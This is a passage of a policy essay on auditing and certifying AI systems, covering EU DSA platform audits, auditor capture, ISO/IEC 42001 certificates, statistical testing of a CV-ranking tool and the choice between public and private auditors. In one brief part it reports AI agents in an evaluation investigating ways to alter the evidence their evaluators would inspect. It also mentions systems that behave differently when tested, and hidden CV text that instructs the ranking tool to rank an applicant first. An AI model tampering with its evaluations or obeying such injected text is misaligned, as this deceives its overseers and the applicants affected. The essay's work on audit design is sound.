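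Platform auditors may also have had less reason to be lenient than a certifier would. A platform can keep operating after a negative verdict, and if it rejects the auditor's recommendations it only has to explain why. A developer refused a compulsory certificate can't sell its system, so it has far more reason to look for a more lenient certifier.

The fall in negative findings from 11% to 6% is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. KPMG, which audits platforms under the DSA, compares different groups of services in the two years. Its percentages also appear to leave out all obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor can therefore improve a platform's figures by declining to judge obligations the platform would have failed.

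### What the auditors would not judge

In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no verdict on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was already investigating Facebook's compliance with them. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to withhold a verdict for this reason, and argues that an outside opinion is especially useful when a regulator already suspects a breach.

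The practice followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an association to which all three accounting firms belong. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. If so, tougher liability might make auditors say less instead of checking more, unless the law also obliges them to reach a verdict.

Many auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY agreed in its contract with Meta to give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the DSA uses a vague term, EY often relied on Meta's own definition. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling to users whom a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. For this rule, the auditors accepted the ages that users had stated.

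The AI Act also lets the maker of a CV-ranking tool set its own thresholds for bias. The DSA reports at least publish many of the platforms' definitions. Holznagel learned from one that Facebook begins to suspend repeat offenders after seven violations in a year, a limit he finds surprisingly generous. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, nobody outside the developer has to see a hiring tool's bias thresholds.

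EY, KPMG and Deloitte also said in first-round reports that they gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked three rules about algorithms on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion and said they had validated how the platform separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't confirm that its recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and reached a negative conclusion.

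Solarova and colleagues examined only four reports, and saw only the public versions. But if this pattern is general, auditors who admit the limits of their tests make their clients look worse than auditors who don't.

Zornetta reports that the auditors found material inaccuracies in nearly all the platforms' published statistics on content moderation. They were weaker at assessing how services behave in use. Campaign groups had noticed that when Facebook and Instagram users switched off personalised recommendations, the setting did not stay off, which arguably made the choice meaningless. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects that EY never asked whether the choice had to be effective.

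### X replaces a critical auditor

FTI Consulting ignored the accounting firms' guidance when it audited X. It judged whether X had met its duties on systemic risks, even though the Commission was already investigating this, and found breaches. For example, X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms and advertising might contribute to harm. No other platform received a negative verdict on systemic risks in that round.

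X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly on the grounds that the Commission might reach a different view. For the second round, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X's new report contained no negative findings on individual obligations, but the overall verdict was negative because of the number of open investigations.

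Albert sees this as a sign of audit capture, and the independence rules did nothing to prevent it. They limit how long a platform may keep an auditor but not how soon it may drop one. A simple remedy would be to appoint auditors for a fixed term of several years, so that a platform would need the Commission's consent to replace one after a bad report.

One switch doesn't prove that platforms generally punish strict auditors. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed firms, and most of the others kept auditors that had given them a negative overall verdict. FTI may also have been wrong to find that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data, since the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

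### The third round

The platforms began publishing their third set of reports in late November 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. At least one platform has therefore kept an auditor that failed it on a sensitive issue.

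Auditors also had clearer criteria this time. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now compare their own procedures with these guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors no longer have to either use the platform's definition or invent their own. A published limit on bias would similarly help the auditor of a CV-ranking tool.

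The third round also has a wider scope. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that auditors will for the first time examine platforms' commitments under a code of conduct on disinformation, as well as new rules on giving researchers access to data. Not all the reports were out by 1 December, so it is too early to count the verdicts.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI product, as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so its developer will soon have to commission yearly audits too. An auditor that gives no opinion on algorithms would report little about a chatbot. The Commission could address the gaps when it evaluates the law, and it has already asked the public for evidence for that evaluation (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*).

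### What developers buy voluntarily

The best-known voluntary certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It covers a firm's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helps write the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A firm hires a certification body, which reads the firm's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the firm follows its procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the early holders.

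The certificate doesn't establish that any particular AI system is safe or fair. Suppose the maker of the CV-ranking tool must, under its own rules, test each new version for bias and have a manager approve the result. It measures an impact ratio of 0.72, and the manager records a reason for accepting it. If the auditor finds that everyone followed the procedure, the firm can keep its certificate even though the tool applicants face still has a ratio of 0.72.

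An employer also has to check which of the developer's products and departments the certificate covers, because the developer chooses its scope. The certificate does not create a legal presumption that the tool complies with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards. The certificate is better suited to large corporate buyers who want evidence that a supplier is well organised, as they already do when they ask for SOC 2 reports.

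Certification bodies for this standard are paid by the companies they audit, which gives them the usual incentive to be lenient. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for their competence since July 2025. Those requirements should keep out unqualified firms, but certifiers that meet them can still compete for clients by offering easier audits.

Specialist firms have done better in New York than under the DSA. A small consultancy can calculate the bias ratios required by Local Law 144 with little more than a dataset and some statistics. A DSA audit covers dozens of obligations at a global company and carries more legal risk, which probably favours large accounting firms. If the EU required audits of CV-ranking tools, the breadth of the requirements would partly determine which firms could compete.

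Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, warn that auditors hired by a developer may give it an undeserved good reputation, which they call "audit washing". They want researchers, journalists and campaign groups to also have access to high-risk systems without needing a contract. This would add checks that no client can cancel, though someone would still have to fund them.

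### How big is the market?

In 2024, the UK government published one of the few official estimates of the market for AI assurance, meaning services and tools for measuring and evaluating AI systems. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms in the UK that sold AI assurance. They employed about 12,600 people and generated about £1 billion. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance. The others included large consultancies and AI developers that sold it alongside their main business.

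This total is a poor guide to how many firms could certify a CV-ranking tool, because it includes advice and software as well as independent audits. A firm that helps a developer build its tests may not be independent enough to judge the results. The department also thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if the government helped it grow. That forecast comes from a department that wants the industry to expand, and it doesn't measure the quality of the audits.

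### Six American companies must find auditors by the end of December

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

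Political pressure has created this demand where buyers had not. But the companies have only four weeks to find auditors, which favours firms they already know. The companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for the minimum standards for internal controls. EY's agreement with Meta shows how much a contract can exclude from an audit. The companies will have decided what their auditors examine before the standards are published, unless the contracts let auditors widen their work afterwards.

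## What can tests and audits show, and which of them need a public body?

A contract can narrow what an auditor examines, but testing has limits even without such restrictions. One bad result shows that the CV-ranking tool can fail, but to estimate how often, the auditor needs a random sample of cases that resemble real use.

### Finding a failure and estimating a failure rate

Suppose a failure means that the tool overlooks a required qualification that the CV plainly states. An auditor picks 300 CVs at random from the kind of applications the tool will handle and finds no failures. The tool may still fail sometimes, because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

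p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a CV-screening tool makes no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. This means that a tool that failed on 1% of CVs or more would pass all 300 trials at most 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so an auditor needs about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. A tool that passes the 300-trial test could still fail on just under 1% of CVs. If it ranked 100,000 applicants a year, it would overlook the qualifications of nearly 1,000 people.

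The bound also applies only to applicants as a whole. If 3% of them belong to a particular minority, the sample will contain about nine of their CVs. Nine clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% for that group.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to cases that paid testers choose, because they look where they expect failures. Suppose 2% of applicants send CVs in an unusual format. The tool fails on 30% of those and on 0.1% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.7%. Testers who concentrate on unusual formats will see it fail about 30% of the time, more than 40 times the true rate. If none of them tries those formats, they may find almost no failures. But a random sample of 300 CVs can also miss the format problem, since it has a 12% chance of containing no failures.

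An auditor can combine the two approaches by sampling the risky cases more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. It might test 150 random CVs in the unusual format and 150 others. If 45 of the first group fail and none of the others do, the estimated overall failure rate is 2% × 30%, or 0.6%. This works only if the auditor knows how common the format is and picks at random within each group.

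### What a valid test requires

Random tests should be the core of every conformity assessment, according to Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which could gain business from such a rule. They argue that the draft AI Act demanded a great deal of paperwork but no testable level of quality, and they would require three things:

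- a definition of the tool's domain of use that is precise enough for others to draw random samples from it;
- minimum performance levels that follow from an analysis of the risks;
- a test of the finished system on independent random samples from that domain.

The definition works best as a set of instructions for drawing a sample. For the CV-ranking tool, the instructions might be to pick a random office vacancy advertised in Austria last year, then a random application for it. Someone who had no part in building the tool should be able to follow them and collect the same kind of CVs. "Applications for jobs in Europe" would be too vague, because two auditors could draw very different samples and reach different verdicts.

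The developer must learn nothing about the test CVs before the test. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a certificate depends on the same 300 CVs every year, information about them will leak into training, and a good score will no longer predict performance on new applicants.

They also reject the idea that representative training data make a system fair. Training doesn't give every example equal influence, so a tool can learn from equal numbers of men and women and still treat them differently. Only a test of the finished tool can measure the difference. But auditors may still need the training data to find the cause of a problem, as Anthropic's experiment with hidden objectives suggested.

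The final law leaves room for this kind of testing, because the thresholds that developers set for themselves must be "probabilistic", as the European Commission's *Article 9* page shows. But the article doesn't mention random sampling or specify how certain the developer must be. Suppose a developer sets a 1% limit and finds eight failures in 1,000 random CVs. The measured rate of 0.8% is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.4%, so the developer can pass a system that a cautious auditor could fail.

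Random tests also don't predict how well a system will withstand deliberate attack. An applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the tool to rank it first. Few of last year's applications may contain this trick, so a random sample would probably miss it, but many applicants could copy it once it became known. Paid testers are more useful here. An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently, or interfere with it. *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay by Depp, recounts how some AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July investigated ways to alter the evidence their evaluators would inspect.

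### What resists a score

Even a well-designed test needs somebody to decide which errors matter most. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and identifies four choices behind any accuracy figure: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and where to set the pass mark. Each choice involves judging whose losses are acceptable.

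Suppose recruiters read 1,000 CVs by hand and judge 50 of the applicants suitable. Two tools then sort the same CVs, and a third simply rejects everyone:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants on the shortlist | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Suitable applicants on the shortlist | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable (precision) | 75% | 45% | none |
| Share of suitable applicants found (recall) | 60% | 90% | 0% |
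| Share of all decisions that are correct (accuracy) | 97% | 94% | 95% |

Rejecting everyone would score higher on accuracy than using tool B. An employer with little time for interviews may prefer tool A, but a suitable applicant has a much better chance with tool B. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall with equal weight, is 0.67 for tool A and 0.60 for tool B. An auditor who saw only that score couldn't tell that tool A misses 20 suitable people and tool B only five. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the measures separately.

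The pass mark is just as debatable. A developer could compare the tool with human recruiters, but would have to choose between the average recruiter and the best one. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, which should explain how to select and validate measures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that it will settle how many errors are acceptable, partly because high-risk uses vary so much and partly because standards committees tend to avoid hard value questions.

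Testing for fair treatment has the same difficulty. A test can show that the tool shortlists disabled applicants less often than others, but it can't determine whether the job justifies the criterion that causes the gap. Nessler and colleagues say that rules against bias achieve little until somebody defines non-discrimination in a way that auditors can test.

Human oversight is harder still to score. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements to practical checks. Five of their seven checks for robustness and accuracy are tests of some kind, but all seven for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can override the system or that it records its actions.

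An auditor can confirm in a few minutes that the CV-ranking tool has an override button, but this doesn't show whether recruiters ever use it. An employer could find out by placing ten strong CVs near the bottom of the ranking and counting how many the recruiters move up. The result would describe only that employer's recruiters at that time, so it couldn't support a certificate that covers every customer. The result might also change quickly. Nessler and colleagues observe that people tend to mistrust an AI assistant at first and trust it too much later.

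### How a certificate goes stale

A test result applies to the version and the use that the auditor examined. EU law requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the developer didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples.

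In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies this rule to a tool that ranks candidates for entry-level jobs at a retailer. The retailer's staff start using the tool to choose employees for promotion. They feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would legally become the developer and have to assess the tool itself. The paper is part of a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from Apple, Microsoft and other members.

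More routine changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly changes how well the tool works for different groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the developer provided.
- The developer replaces the language model underneath the tool with a newer one.

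Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview. A tool can treat men and women equally at one cut-off and very unequally at another, without any change to its code. Schnurr points out that the developer has a strategic choice about how many future changes to list in the first assessment, because the more it lists, the fewer will require a new assessment. Under internal control, nobody outside the firm has to approve that list before the tool goes on sale.

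A change to one AI system can also undermine the certificate of another that depends on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate, but the alarm system relies on those estimates and may now work less well, even though it hasn't changed. The CV-ranking tool could have the same problem if it relies on another company's software to extract the text from the CVs.

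Strictly, each new version needs its own random test, because an update that helps on average can still harm some applicants. If experts charged €20 to judge each test CV, a test of 300 CVs would cost €6,000, and testing monthly updates would cost €72,000 a year. Reusing the same CVs would save money, but the developer could tune the tool to them. Nessler and colleagues suggest allowing a small number of controlled updates before a new assessment. The auditor could rerun a short test after each update and keep the full test for larger changes.

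The notified body's certificate can last four years for an Annex III system, but Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about frontier AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the model stays the same, its developer may relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining new releases as they happen and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously.

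A certificate for the CV-ranking tool could likewise name the version, the languages, the types of job and the range of cut-offs that the auditor tested. An employer that moved outside that range would know that the certificate no longer covered its use.

### What different kinds of access allow an auditor to conclude

An auditor who can only submit CVs and see how the system ranks them can measure a gap between groups. To trace the cause, the auditor may need the training data or access to the model's internal workings. Finding out whether the developer tested ten versions and reported only the best result requires the company's records. The auditor also needs a way to compare the test copy with the product on sale to be sure that the findings apply to real applicants.

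Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor can see and how far it must trust the company. They wrote the levels for developers of the most capable general-purpose models:

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Outputs from several versions and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in documentation | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
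| 2, moderate | Some internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models, data and decisions, for several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
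| 4, very high | Continuous checks of systems and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026 and the upper two in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested heavily in research.

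An auditor at the first level might report that it found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At the second level, it could add that it had repeated some of the company's own tests and got the same results. Neither statement rules out fraud. A reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which statement the auditor is making, so the certificate should state the level.

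The levels apply only partly to high-risk AI. A frontier developer may run dozens of models, some of them unreleased, and an audit of its best-known product can miss a riskier one. A small firm that sells a single CV-ranking tool has fewer other systems for an audit to miss. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a first-level audit can show a good deal about a company that does little besides develop the audited system. The prices they give are also a poor guide to the cost of auditing such a firm.

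But the same firm might build special versions for its largest customers. If an auditor tests the standard version and a supermarket chain uses one with different weights, the certificate isn't evidence of how the chain's version treats applicants. The auditor would need a list of every version in use and would itself have to choose which ones to test.

### Does a finite test justify permission to sell?

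Depp, writing for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, argues that governments shouldn't make passing tests a condition of selling AI. No finite set of tests can show that a system will never misbehave with some new user, tool or update. In Depp's view, much of the knowledge about an AI system's safety emerges only as hospitals, banks and others try the system in their own circumstances. A compulsory checkpoint would therefore give false confidence. It would also protect large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

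The first claim is correct, as the 1% bound on 300 clean trials shows. But a regulator can make a sensible decision without proof that a tool never fails. Suppose it tests each tool on 1,000 random CVs and allows at most four failures. A tool that fails on 1% of CVs would pass only about 3% of the time, while one that fails on 0.1% would pass more than 99% of the time. The regulator would sometimes be wrong, but far less often than if it let every tool through or guessed.

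Depp also concedes to the other side that clinical trials produce useful evidence about the populations and uses they study, and that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it. He recommends assurance cases as an alternative to licensing. In an assurance case, a company presents its evidence that a system is safe enough for one stated purpose, along with the limits of that claim. A certifier could examine a claim that limited. The CV-ranking tool suits this approach better than a general-purpose model does because it has one main use.

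Depp would leave customers, auditors, insurers and courts to judge this evidence. That might work for a bank buying software to protect its own money. But customers and insurers have little reason to look for harm to rejected applicants, who seldom learn enough to sue.

The objection about small firms is stronger. A €50,000 assessment costs 0.1% of revenue for a firm with sales of €50 million, but 10% for one with sales of €500,000. A levy proportional to sales would reduce this burden. Depp's point about updates is also strong, since one test can't justify permission that lasts for years. A certificate with stated conditions, which the issuer can withdraw, is much easier to defend.

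### Which parts of an audit need a public body?

If a state does make sale depend on an assessment, it needn't carry out every part of the work itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. They divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where:

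- the risks were uncertain;
- failures could seriously harm outsiders;
- it was expensive to verify that a company followed the rules;
- the audit involved sensitive information.

They were also more involved in concentrated markets, where fewer companies need audits. Private auditors had an advantage in markets with many companies because they could expand more easily.

Aviation and telecoms are at opposite ends of this comparison. Public officials take a large part in all three steps of approving a new aircraft, because an accident could kill hundreds of people and verification requires inspections and test flights. For phones and other devices that emit radio waves, private bodies collect and judge the evidence and the public regulator only supervises those bodies, because the devices are numerous and testing them is fairly standardised. Stein and colleagues estimate that the American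 government has about 1,800 staff for this work in aviation and fewer than 30 in telecoms.

For the most capable AI models, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies themselves run safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internals or sensitive information, such as tests of whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under public supervision, private auditors could do most governance and security audits, as well as standard tests that need only a model's outputs. Based on comparisons with industries of similar risk, they think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, far more than the 36 in the Commission's evaluation unit.

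The comparison describes how governments have divided the work, and doesn't measure whether the division was effective. Heavy public involvement in aviation didn't prevent the failures in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. Some of the measures are also crude. Stein and colleagues judged how uncertain a risk was partly by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development. Nor does their recommendation cover products built on AI models, so applying the criteria to high-risk systems requires some judgement:

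| Criterion | CV-ranking tool | Face recognition for police |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium: the kinds of bias are familiar, but their extent isn't | Medium: error rates are measurable, but lighting and cameras vary |
| Harm to outsiders | Medium for each person, but spread over many applicants | High: wrongful stops and arrests |
| Cost of verification | Low for paired CVs, high for missed talent | Low in a laboratory, high in the street |
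| Sensitivity of the information | Medium: personal data and trade secrets | High: police databases, and weaknesses that suspects could exploit |
| Number of audits | Probably high | Probably low |

The CV-ranking tool is closer to the telecoms model. Suppose 200 such tools are on sale and a full audit takes 60 working days of staff time. Auditing them all once a year would take 12,000 working days, which is the work of about 55 full-time staff. Private auditors could supply that labour more flexibly than a public agency could.

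A public body should still set the limit on bias, because that limit determines how much harm applicants must accept. It should also hold the secret test CVs, since a private certifier would have a commercial reason to let clients see them. The public body could also run those CVs through each tool to check the private auditors, much as the back-checks did in Gujarat. If each run took three days and every tool needed four a year, 11 people could do the work.

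Police face recognition is closer to aviation, and the AI Act already makes a market surveillance authority the notified body for it. There are few systems to assess, so even a small team might manage if it could test them with the cameras and lighting that officers use. A private company that installs face recognition in its shops would normally use a private notified body. These systems could cause many of the same harms, such as security guards stopping the wrong person, so the criteria would support public testing of at least a sample of them too.

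Public control of testing also creates a conflict of interest when the police are the customer. If the ministry that runs the police has paid for a face-recognition system and announced it to voters, it may not want to hear that the system misidentifies people. The testing authority therefore needs its own budget and legal protection against interference by that ministry.
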